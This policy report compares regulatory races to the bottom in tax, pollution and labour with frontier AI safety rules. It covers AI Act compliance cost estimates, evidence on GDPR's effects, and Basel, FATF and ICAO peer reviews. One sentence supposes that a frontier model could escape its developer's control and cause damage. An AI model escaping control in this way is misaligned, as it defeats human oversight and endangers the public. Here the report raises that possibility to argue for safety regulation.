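The global minimum tax led even places that had benefited from low taxes to raise them. Ireland, whose ordinary rate is 12.5%, introduced a top-up to 15% for large groups, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, created one. A common minimum can therefore stop a race to the bottom, at least when members can collect the tax that an outsider does not.

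The United States signed the political agreement, but Congress never passed the law needed to implement it. On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared in a memorandum that the deal had no force in the United States, and said he was recapturing the country's "sovereignty and economic competitiveness". This report treats that as leaving a political commitment. Other countries could still tax American multinationals under the rules, so Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main international parts of the system, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

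The wider group of countries behind the minimum tax accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. Multinationals with an American parent company no longer owe the top-up taxes that one country charges on profits earned in another. They still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders, so a subsidiary in Ireland still pays 15%. The justification is that the United States already has its own minimum taxes. But its tax on foreign profits generally lets a company average its taxes across high-tax and low-tax countries, which leaves more room to benefit from a tax haven than testing each country separately would.

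The American competitiveness argument had an obvious weakness, because the minimum tax also applied to European and Japanese rivals and so removed a difference between competitors. The administration had a better complaint that American groups faced their own country's minimum taxes as well as the new ones. The foreign rules could also cancel some of the benefit of American tax credits for research. Those complaints supported adjusting the calculation, but not the full exemption that the United States obtained.

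The agreement survived in a weaker form. Its members exempted the largest economy, the United States, kept the 15% floor for everyone else, and planned to review the arrangement by 2029. The alternative was a conflict that might have destroyed the whole system. Governments that share an AI safety standard could easily face the same choice, because most of the leading developers are American.

### How frontier AI compares

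Environmental, labour and tax policy differ in what can move to another jurisdiction, how much the rules cost, how easily outsiders can see whether they are enforced, and who suffers when they are lax.

| | Pollution | Workers' rights | Corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence of a race** | Mixed, with stronger signs in recent work | Governments follow each other, mainly in practice | Strong among open economies |
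| **What can move** | Factories, slowly and at great expense | Light manufacturing fairly easily, mines hardly at all | Profits, often on paper |
| **Size of the burden** | Usually 1–2% of value added, over 10% in a few sectors | Large where wages are a big share of costs | A large share of profits |
| **What outsiders can see** | Rules, but not how strictly officials apply them | Laws, but not how employers treat organisers | Tax rates, which governments publish |
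| **Who suffers from lax rules** | Local people and often people far away | Mostly the country's own workers | Mostly other countries' budgets |

Frontier AI is easier to move than a steelworks but harder to move than a patent. A data centre is expensive and needs a great deal of electricity, so a developer will not abandon one to avoid a safety test. But developers keep building new data centres and choose a location for each, and they can copy a trained model to another country in hours. Rules on training or internal use are therefore exposed to something like tax competition, unlike rules on sales, which still apply after a developer moves.

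The cost of AI safety rules is hard to estimate because it depends on how governments write them. If a rule only requires developers to run tests and write reports, it probably resembles pollution control, which costs most industries too little to make them move. If it delays every model by several months, it could matter as much as a large tax. The average effect in the pollution studies is a poor guide on its own, because the largest effects were in a few heavily burdened industries. Frontier AI could be one of those, or it could be closer to a lightly burdened industry such as publishing.

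Outsiders can see very little of how a government enforces AI safety rules, which makes AI resemble pollution and labour rather than tax. Anyone can look up a tax rate, and accountants can work out whether a corporate group has paid 15%, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an official questioned a developer's test results or merely filed them. If governments compete over AI safety, they will probably keep their laws and enforce them less, as the labour evidence suggests. A minimum standard written only into law would then do little to prevent this competition, just as federal minimum rules did not stop American states from competing through weaker inspections.

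Harm from AI can cross borders at least as easily as pollution. *Downwind and Out*, a study of American power plants, found that 50–75% of their emissions leave the state of origin within 12 hours. AI resembles tax in that much of the harm falls abroad, and tax is the field with the strongest race to the bottom. However, unlike a country that cuts its tax rate, a country with a frontier developer risks a disaster at home if it lowers its AI safety standard, because a model that escapes its developer's control could do its first damage there.

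## How much do AI safety rules cost in competitiveness?

For developers of frontier models, compliance spending looks small, and even a month's delay could cost them more than compliance does. For companies that make high-risk systems, compliance can take a sizeable share of a product's budget, and published estimates of the total cost for the EU differ more than tenfold.

Safety rules can hurt a jurisdiction's competitiveness in four ways. Companies spend money on tests, paperwork and staff. They release products later than their rivals. They drop some products or keep them out of the regulated market. Some companies or investors go elsewhere. Adding these effects together can count the same loss twice. For example, if a start-up abandons a product and so never raises money for it, that counts as both a lost product and lost investment.

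Rules for high-risk uses and rules for frontier models apply to different companies. A typical high-risk system might be software that ranks job applicants, made by a company with a few dozen staff. Frontier rules apply to a handful of developers that spend hundreds of millions of euros on a model.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Commission ordered a cost study before it proposed the AI Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) listed the tasks that the planned rules would create, estimated how long each would take, priced the time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, the total came to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Robustness and accuracy tests were the largest item, at €10,733, followed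 by human oversight at €7,764.

The estimate for the whole EU scales up the cost of one system, assuming that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk and deducting 36% for work that companies would do without the law. On these assumptions, compliance would cost the EU economy between €347 million and €726 million in 2025. The range comes from two forecasts of how fast the AI market would grow.

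Some of these assumptions probably make the estimate too low. At a workshop, most experts said €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The estimate also excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants. The 36% deduction is based on how much data each industry uses, which is a rough guide to whether a company already tests its AI properly.

Certification adds between €16,800 and €23,000 to the cost of each AI system that needs an outside assessment. The lower figure is for products that already go through a safety assessment, because one round of testing can cover both. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who runs the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that makers of machines and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules. Combining the assessments partly addresses this concern by making the AI part cheaper, but the companies still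 pay for it on top of the existing assessment.

The heaviest burden falls on small companies that have no quality management system, meaning a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. For a company with a single €170,000 product, the system could cost more than the product. A company with ten products can spread the cost across them, and many manufacturers already have such a system. But Renda and colleagues warned that the initial expense might deter newcomers from developing high-risk systems.

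The Commission's own estimates of the one-off costs were lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* includes these figures alongside a negative opinion on the impact assessment from the Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body.

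Mueller (2021), a critic of the Act, gave a far higher total in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* He estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

Mueller based his total on the Commission's study. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had apparently used the study's upper estimate for all AI systems, without deducting for what companies already do. The arithmetic supports CEPS, because the study's highest yearly figures for the EU, with every AI system covered and nothing deducted, add up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025.

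The same yearly figures can show which assumption matters most. The table gives the five-year cost under the study's faster market forecast.

| Share of AI systems covered | No deduction for existing practice | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the study's assumption) | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's share of "high-risk" sectors) | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

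Most of the disagreement is therefore about coverage. Mueller himself put about 35% of the economy in high-risk sectors, which would imply a cost of about €11 billion rather than €31 billion. CEPS replied that even 35% was too high, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not software that plans timetables.

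The 10% figure for the share of AI systems that are high-risk is also an assumption, and doubling it would double the cost. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10% figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), citing the Act's expansive definition of high-risk systems, and asked for a substitute assessment. Mueller also argued that the debate depended on this share, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

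Mueller's estimate that investment would fall by 20% is harder to defend. Adding 17% to the cost of a tenth of AI systems raises the overall cost of AI by 1.7%, and investors would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to cost to cut their spending by a fifth in response. The effect on particular companies could be much larger. Mueller warned in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or mid-sized company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS thought he had probably added the €330,000 cost of a quality system to its €71,400 upkeep, a total that only a company with no existing quality system would pay.

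The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so companies have not yet had to bear these costs. In its proposal to the European Parliament and Council, the Commission expected the Omnibus to save businesses, national authorities and the public a combined €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. The supporting analysis often relies on the AI Act's original impact assessment, so errors in the original cost figures may carry over into the estimated savings.

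The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a much larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers the whole digital package, including changes to rules on data and cybersecurity, so we can infer little from it about the cost of AI safety. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings with streamlined AI and data* reports that simpler documentation for small and mid-sized companies should save €225 million a year. If so, a government can ease the burden on many of the companies that struggle most by simplifying their paperwork while keeping the tests.

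### Frontier models

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, estimated what duties on frontier AI would cost developers. It used the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was stricter on general-purpose models than the other proposals then under negotiation. It compared compliance costs to a developer's total investment in a model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staff costs.

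The estimate assumes that a developer hires five extra people for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations, and that the evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in computing power. Outside evaluators cost another €101,162 to €410,201, depending on the size of the model. Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 regardless of size. For the smallest model considered, the total is about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment. For a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of €2 billion.

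The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its percentages are low partly because it counted the full price of the chips against a single model, although a developer can reuse them. It put the cost of compliance at 0.22% for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. If only a tenth of the hardware cost counted towards that model, the share would rise to about 1.2%, which is still modest. Other assumptions raise the estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one.

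More importantly, the estimate covers tests and paperwork but not the cost of fixing problems that the tests reveal. If evaluators find that a model helps people make a biological weapon, the developer may have to retrain it, restrict it or abandon it. That could cost far more than €1.4 million, though the test is meant to prompt such action.

The rules that followed differ in how much they require. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 applies its most extensive requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer at that threshold would spend about 0.3% of its revenue on compliance if its costs matched The Future Society's estimate for the largest models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires more, including risk assessments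 before release and often outside evaluation, so its cost is probably closer to that of the 2023 draft. The additional cost of any of these rules is lower for developers that already publish safety plans and test their models.

### What a month's delay costs

Testing a model takes staff time, and it also delays the release if the finished model has to wait for the result. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation of the largest models would take more than five months. This may not delay the release at all if evaluators work alongside the engineers during training, but if they start when training ends, the developer could lose much of its lead.

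Open models, which anyone can download and run, compete with the models that companies sell. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and earns $100 million a month while its model is ahead of the open ones, then $60 million a month once they catch up. Without a safety review, each model spends four months ahead and two level, and earns $520 million. With a one-month review, it spends three months ahead and three level, and earns $480 million.

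The review costs this developer $40 million per model, or about 8% of its income. The $40 million is roughly 25 times The Future Society's estimate of compliance spending on the largest models. The loss equals the length of the delay multiplied by the drop in monthly income when rivals catch up. If customers were loyal and monthly income fell only to $90 million, the same review would cost $10 million.

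The calculation also assumes that open developers catch up on the same date whether or not the review takes place. Some of them learn by studying the models that leading companies release. If they always needed four months after a release to match it, the review would delay them too, and the reviewed developer would keep its full four-month lead. A rule that applied to every developer would have a similar effect.

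The four-month gap is between open and closed models, not between China and the United States, since American companies have published open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Epoch compared the two countries in January 2026 and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. David Sacks's June 2026 estimate of six to nine months is consistent with that average.

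A one-month review shortens a seven-month lead by about a seventh. The strategic loss is even smaller if the developer can use the model in its own research during the review, but a government that worries about dangerous internal use may not allow that.

Makers of high-risk systems face a different delay because they need technical standards that explain how to comply. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, a company may need 6 to 12 months to implement one standard, and Europe's standards bodies were considering about 35. The article called for fewer standards and at least 12 more months to comply, and the Omnibus gave makers of standalone systems 16 more months.

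### AI products withheld from Europe

Several companies have launched AI products in the EU late or not at all, and in the best-known cases they blamed privacy or competition laws. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's data protection authority said Google had not given it enough information about how Bard would comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, two months after the wider release.

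Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after the same authority asked it to delay training models on Europeans' public posts. It released a text version there in March 2025. In July 2024, Meta also told Axios that it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's concern was the GDPR, not the AI Act.

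Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after their American launch. It blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors, and said that opening its systems could compromise users' security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision to delay as an admission that it wanted to offer AI only where it did not have to allow competition.

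All of these delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models started to apply, so they are not evidence about those duties. Companies also have an incentive to blame a law they dislike when a product is late for other reasons. The cases do show that companies will hold back a product from a market of 450 million people when they are unsure what a regulator will accept.

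Withholding a product immediately hurts its potential users. A French company that gets an AI tool five months after its American competitor loses five months of any productivity gain from the tool. The developer loses European sales but does not fall behind a rival that faces the same law.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the wider costs of a digital rule. It took effect across the EU on one day in May 2018, so economists can compare companies before and after that date, and Europe with the United States.

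*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares how start-up funding changed in the EU and the United States after GDPR. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. This is short-run evidence against Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets.

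The method uses American investment to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. But 2018 was an exceptionally strong year for American start-ups, soon after a large cut in corporate tax, and that could make Europe look worse than it was. Investment that moves between Europe and America also counts twice. If an investor moves €10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the gap grows by €20 million. The first months after a law takes effect may also be unusually bad, because investors wait to see how authorities enforce it.

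In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to be withdrawn, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated, using a model of the app market, that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by about a third in the long run.

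Counting exits alone exaggerates the loss, because an abandoned torch app counts as much as a popular messaging service. The missing new apps matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. But the law affected the whole store at once, so the researchers had no unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in 2018, including changes to Google's own rules for developers, could account for part of the fall. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy users gained.

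In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and co-authors used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that European companies cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American companies. They calculated that this was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. A 2024 study of patents by Carl Benedikt Frey and co-authors suggests that companies exposed to the European market turned to forms of AI that rely less on users' data, although their AI patenting may have fallen overall.

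Small companies suffered most. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2024), Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies around the world by how much they depended on European customers. Among exposed companies, profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% on average, but large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many suppliers as before, so data from only the first few weeks would not have shown that the fall was temporary.

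These results are a better guide to high-risk rules than to frontier rules. Like the GDPR, high-risk rules impose documentation and data duties on many companies, including small ones, for which a fixed cost can make a product unprofitable. Frontier rules apply to a few large developers, and the GDPR hurt large companies least. Frontier rules also require tests of a finished or nearly finished model, while the GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which companies rely on every day.

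The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so much of its cost fell on European companies' competitors too. The fall in profits that Frey and Presidente measured is therefore not in itself a loss of European competitiveness. The venture capital study is more relevant to competitiveness, because investors can avoid European start-ups altogether.

Companies' threats to leave a jurisdiction are weaker evidence than investment figures. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if the EU's AI rules proved too hard to meet. Within days, Altman said the company had no plans to leave.

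## How do international peer reviews test whether a country has adopted a standard?

A government that claims its rivals escape the burden of a standard needs a way to check. Banking, financial crime and aviation all have regular reviews that help with this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision compares its members' regulations with an agreed standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rates both a country's laws against money laundering and how well they work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments supervise aviation. The United States also separately assesses foreign aviation authorities, and restricts airlines from countries that fail.

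### How the Basel Committee reviews banking rules

The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions with about 90% of the world's banking assets. Its best-known standards concern how much capital a bank must have, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that needs less capital can make more loans with the same capital, so a government that relaxes the rules may give its banks an advantage over foreign ones.

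The Basel Committee has reviewed its members' rules since 2012. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the current method. A review takes about a year and begins with a self-assessment, in which the jurisdiction reports how its rules match the standard.

The Committee's secretariat then chooses a team of experts who are independent of that jurisdiction. For the latest capital rules, the team typically has a leader and six assessors, with two assessors covering each part. One compares the domestic rules with the Basel standard line by line and flags anything that doesn't clearly comply. The other removes flagged items where the wording differs but the result is practically the same. The jurisdiction receives the remaining list and can explain itself or supply data.

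Assessors count only binding rules, not advice, as adoption of a standard. To decide whether a document is binding, they consider whether it is public, whether banks treat it as binding, whether a court would probably uphold it, and whether a bank that ignored it would face real consequences.

The team next estimates how much each deviation matters, which the Committee calls its materiality. It uses data from a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60% of the assets of all banks subject to the standard. For example, a bank with €50 billion of capital and €500 billion of risk-weighted assets (a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones) has a capital ratio of 10%. If the domestic rules leave out €25 billion of risk-weighted assets that the Basel standard would include, the ratio under the standard is about 9.5%, so the deviation overstates the bank's ratio by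 about half a percentage point.

Deviations that are harmless individually can matter together. Large banks can use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, but the result can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Suppose a bank's models give €400 billion and the domestic version of the formula gives €530 billion. The minimum is then €384 billion, which the bank already exceeds. If the domestic formula contains two deviations that each lower its result by €20 billion, correcting either one raises the minimum to €399 billion, still below the bank's €400 billion. Correcting both raises it to €413 billion, and the bank needs more capital. Assessors therefore also calculate the effect of correcting all the deviations at once.

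Assessors must use their judgment on deviations that can't be expressed in numbers, such as a missing rule on how a bank must supervise its own models. They also consider whether a deviation that is harmless today could become important within three years. Because they look at effects on the level playing field as well as on financial stability, their reviews help test the claim that foreign competitors face looser rules.

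Each part of the rules receives one of four grades, and so does the whole:

- **Compliant:** there are no deviations, or they have no impact.
- **Largely compliant:** their combined impact is limited.
- **Partially non-compliant:** their combined impact is significant.
- **Non-compliant:** their combined impact is severe, or the jurisdiction hasn't adopted the standard.

The overall grade should normally be at most one step above the lowest grade for any part. Rules stricter than the standard count as compliant, but they can't make up for weaker rules elsewhere.

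The jurisdiction sees a draft with provisional grades. It can still change its rules, and the changes count if they are made by a cut-off date roughly three months before publication. This may be the most useful stage of the review, because a government can avoid a bad grade by fixing the problem. A separate team of three or four reviewers then checks that the grades are in proportion to the deviations. The Committee meets to approve the report by consensus. The jurisdiction's representatives may comment at the meeting but take no part in the decision. The Committee then publishes the report with the jurisdiction's response.

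A government that hasn't published its final rules by a fixed date is temporarily listed as non-compliant. For the latest risk-based capital rules, that date is 1 January 2028. A transition period longer than the Basel standard allows also counts as a deviation. This could affect the EU, which has postponed new rules on banks' trading books.

### The EU's grade in 2014

The Basel Committee published its report on the EU's capital rules, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, in December 2014. The Committee rated eight of the 14 components compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. The overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the second lowest.

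The non-compliant component concerned derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The Basel standard requires banks to hold capital in case the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, but the EU exempted certain derivatives. The materially non-compliant component covered banks' use of their own models for credit risk, where the problems were mainly in the treatment of lending to small businesses, larger companies and governments.

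Twelve of the 14 components received one of the top two grades, so an average would have made the EU look much better. But it would have hidden the exemption, which mattered to banks elsewhere that had to hold capital against similar contracts. Under the current handbook, a jurisdiction with one non-compliant component would still normally get no better than the EU's overall grade. The component grades are therefore a better guide than the overall grade to how much of the standard a jurisdiction has adopted.

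The Basel Committee renamed this grade "partially non-compliant" in October 2025 for greater clarity, according to a note added to its previous handbook, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022). The new name sounds milder, but the definition still requires a significant impact on financial stability or fair competition.

The EU faced no fine, and its banks lost no access to foreign markets. A jurisdiction has to report back to the Committee only if it changes its rules, so one that leaves a deviation in place can say nothing until the next review, which may not come for years. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025), as updated that December, lists no review of the EU's risk-based capital rules since 2014, though the Committee has reviewed its rules on liquidity and large exposures. The EU has since amended its capital rules, so the 2014 grade is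 a poor guide to its current law.

### The Basel method's blind spot

Basel reviewers don't check whether banks obey the rules or whether supervisors enforce them. According to the handbook, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess the quality of supervision in a separate programme, against a different set of Basel principles.

This division of work avoids duplication, but it means a jurisdiction could get the top Basel grade while its supervisors ignored violations. Competition between governments may well lead to such lax enforcement, as it seems to have done with mining rules in American states.

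### The bankers' complaint

Hugh Carney of the American Bankers Association, which represents US banks, raises a different objection in *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* (Carney, 2025). He argues that the reviews check individual requirements instead of outcomes. He wants them to consider how much capital a country's rules require overall, and to give credit where American rules are stricter than the standard.

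Carney's main example concerns securitisations, which are bundles of loans that investors can buy in slices. The Basel method relied partly on credit ratings, but the Dodd-Frank Act stopped American regulators from using them. The regulators adopted their own formula, which by their analysis required more capital on average. In its 2014 review of the United States, the Committee still counted the formula against them. Carney believes this discourages sound innovation.

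He has a point about capital. A euro of capital absorbs any loss, whichever rule required the bank to hold it, so strict rules in one area can compensate for lax ones in another. This is less true of most safety standards, since better pilot training, for example, doesn't make up for cracked wings.

Even for capital, an average can be misleading. Suppose the Basel standard requires €10 of capital for each of two securities, while a domestic formula requires €6 for the first and €16 for the second. The formula is stricter on average, but a bank that buys only the first security needs 40% less capital than the standard requires. And some of the strict American rules that Carney cites apply only to the largest banks, so they can't offset a lenient rule for smaller ones.

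Reviewing the text of rules gives more comparable results than the method he proposes, because every jurisdiction faces the same list of requirements. The results are also harder to dispute, because anyone can compare the domestic rule with the Basel one. If countries earned credit for being stricter elsewhere, the Committee would have to decide how much a tough stress test is worth against an exemption for derivatives, and each member would favor an answer that suited its own banks.

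Carney also exaggerates how mechanical the reviews are. Assessors ignore differences in wording that don't affect the result and measure the rest by their impact on banks' capital. The Committee's 2025 handbook, published six months after his article, tells them to put substance before form, though it still gives no credit for stricter rules.

The association's own interest also matters. Carney calls many of the extra American requirements redundant and wants regulators to remove them, and he acknowledges that the reviews would then need much less reform. So his complaint is partly an argument for looser rules at home. He also wants to measure the capital that the rules require, so his method wouldn't reveal lax enforcement either.

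### How the FATF rates laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It deals with enforcement directly through peer reviews, called mutual evaluations, in which experts from several countries assess another country. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022) describes two separate sets of ratings for these reviews.

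The technical compliance ratings cover the 40 FATF Recommendations. For each one, assessors check whether the country has the necessary laws, regulations and powers, and grade the country from compliant to non-compliant. The effectiveness ratings cover 11 results that a working system should deliver, and range from low to high. The two kinds of rating correspond roughly to formal and substantive adherence.

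For example, a country may have a law that requires companies to register their real owners. To rate technical compliance, assessors read the law and check that it covers the right companies. To rate effectiveness, they check whether the register is accurate, whether the authorities punish false entries, and whether detectives use the register to trace stolen money. A parliament can fix the law in a few months, but the police may need years to learn to use the register.

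Assessors can't learn all this from documents, so they also visit the country. They question ministers' staff, police, prosecutors, supervisors and private firms, and compare what they hear with case records and statistics. Under FATF guidance, the country must demonstrate that its action is effective. If assessors had to prove that it wasn't, a government could protect its rating by keeping no records.

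Effectiveness is harder to compare across countries than legal text. Forty money laundering convictions a year might be impressive for a small country but low for a world financial centre. A country with few convictions may have little money laundering, or its police may not look for it. Assessors therefore judge results against the risks each country faces. This makes the ratings more informative than a legal checklist, but it also gives a government more room to argue that the assessors misunderstood its situation.

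### The grey list and the black list

Follow-up after an evaluation depends on how serious the problems are. Most countries report on their progress, and those that need major improvements are monitored more closely. Countries with fundamental problems enter a separate process that can put them on a public list. According to the trade publication AML Intelligence, these countries have a year after their evaluation is published to improve, and go on the list if they don't.

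Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them by set dates. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and added none, which left 18.

The "black list" is for the most serious cases. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that it still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar it asks only for stricter checks on customers and transactions, but it has threatened countermeasures if the country doesn't make more progress by February 2027.

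Côte d'Ivoire shows how a country gets off the grey list. The FATF listed it in October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the country improved access to information on who owns companies and increased investigations and prosecutions. In June 2026 the FATF decided that the plan was substantially complete. Assessors visited only after that decision, to verify that the reforms were working and likely to last.

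When a country is grey-listed, foreign banks may examine its transactions more closely, which takes time and money. Grey-listing doesn't oblige them to stop dealing with the country or to apply extra checks to every customer there. But a bad FATF evaluation can still hurt a country's businesses in a way a bad Basel grade doesn't. The pressure is probably greatest on smaller economies that depend on foreign banks, and weaker on countries with a major financial centre.

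### What changed in the current FATF round

The FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024. It plans to complete the round in six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten years on average, so ratings should be less out of date. Under its procedures (FATF, 2022), the order of evaluations depends on the time since a country's last one, its level of risk, and the size of its economy and financial sector.

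Countries now have three years after an evaluation to correct their deficiencies. Countries that don't automatically face further measures, which can include a public warning. Automatic measures matter in a peer review because officials who must vote to criticise another government may prefer to give it one more chance.

The FATF also revised its listing process to focus on countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system and to support those with few resources. At its October 2026 meeting, it agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Such countries can easily assign scarce staff to legal details while larger problems go unsolved. At the same meeting, the FATF adopted evaluations of the United States and Mexico, due for publication in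 December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

During follow-up between evaluations, countries can choose whether to seek new ratings, and AML Intelligence warns that this can make the ratings misleading. A government has an obvious reason to request new ratings only where it has improved.

### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

ICAO audits governments on whether their aviation authorities can make airlines, airports and air traffic controllers follow international safety standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* divides this ability into eight critical elements. Five mostly cover what an authority needs before it can supervise anyone: aviation law, detailed regulations, an organisation with money and staff, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance. The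 other three cover the work of supervision, which consists of licensing operators, monitoring them, and resolving safety problems.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 items in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. An answer is satisfactory only if the country provides enough evidence. Questions that don't apply are left out, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. The result is the effective implementation score:

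effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

At the end of 2024, the average score was 68.67%.

Because every question counts equally, a country can get a reasonable score with good laws and poor inspections. Suppose 700 questions apply, with 400 on the first five elements and 300 on the last three. A country that satisfies 360 of the 400 and 130 of the 300 scores 70% overall, but only 43% on its supervisory work. ICAO therefore calculates a separate implementation score for the last three elements. It also scores the priority questions, which are those with a significant effect on operational safety.

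ICAO likewise checks documents and practice differently when a country claims to have fixed a problem. Experts at headquarters can confirm that a government has passed a law or written a procedure. To check other corrections, ICAO sends a team to collect evidence in the country.

Scores can change considerably between audits. Over ten years of repeat audits, ICAO found 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.34. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that audits improve supervision, which may be right, but the 39 declines show that a good score can quickly become outdated. ICAO chooses which member states to visit partly by risk, and by the end of 2024 it had carried out no activity under the current approach in 34 of the 193.

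ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, an online viewer, lets anyone compare countries' scores. ICAO also identifies "significant safety concerns", which mean that a government isn't providing enough oversight, though a particular airline or aircraft there may be safe. ICAO can't stop a country's airlines from flying abroad, but other governments can.

### US restrictions on foreign airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to fly there, or sell seats jointly with American carriers. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the assessments use the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) eight elements of safety oversight and test whether a country complies with ICAO standards on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness.

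An FAA team of inspectors and an aviation lawyer usually spends about a week with the country's aviation authority, working through a published checklist and examining a sample of records. The team may also visit airlines, but only to verify how the authority supervises them, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*. If the team finds that the country doesn't meet the standards, the FAA holds final discussions in which the authority can present its corrections. The FAA can rely on other trustworthy information instead of a visit.

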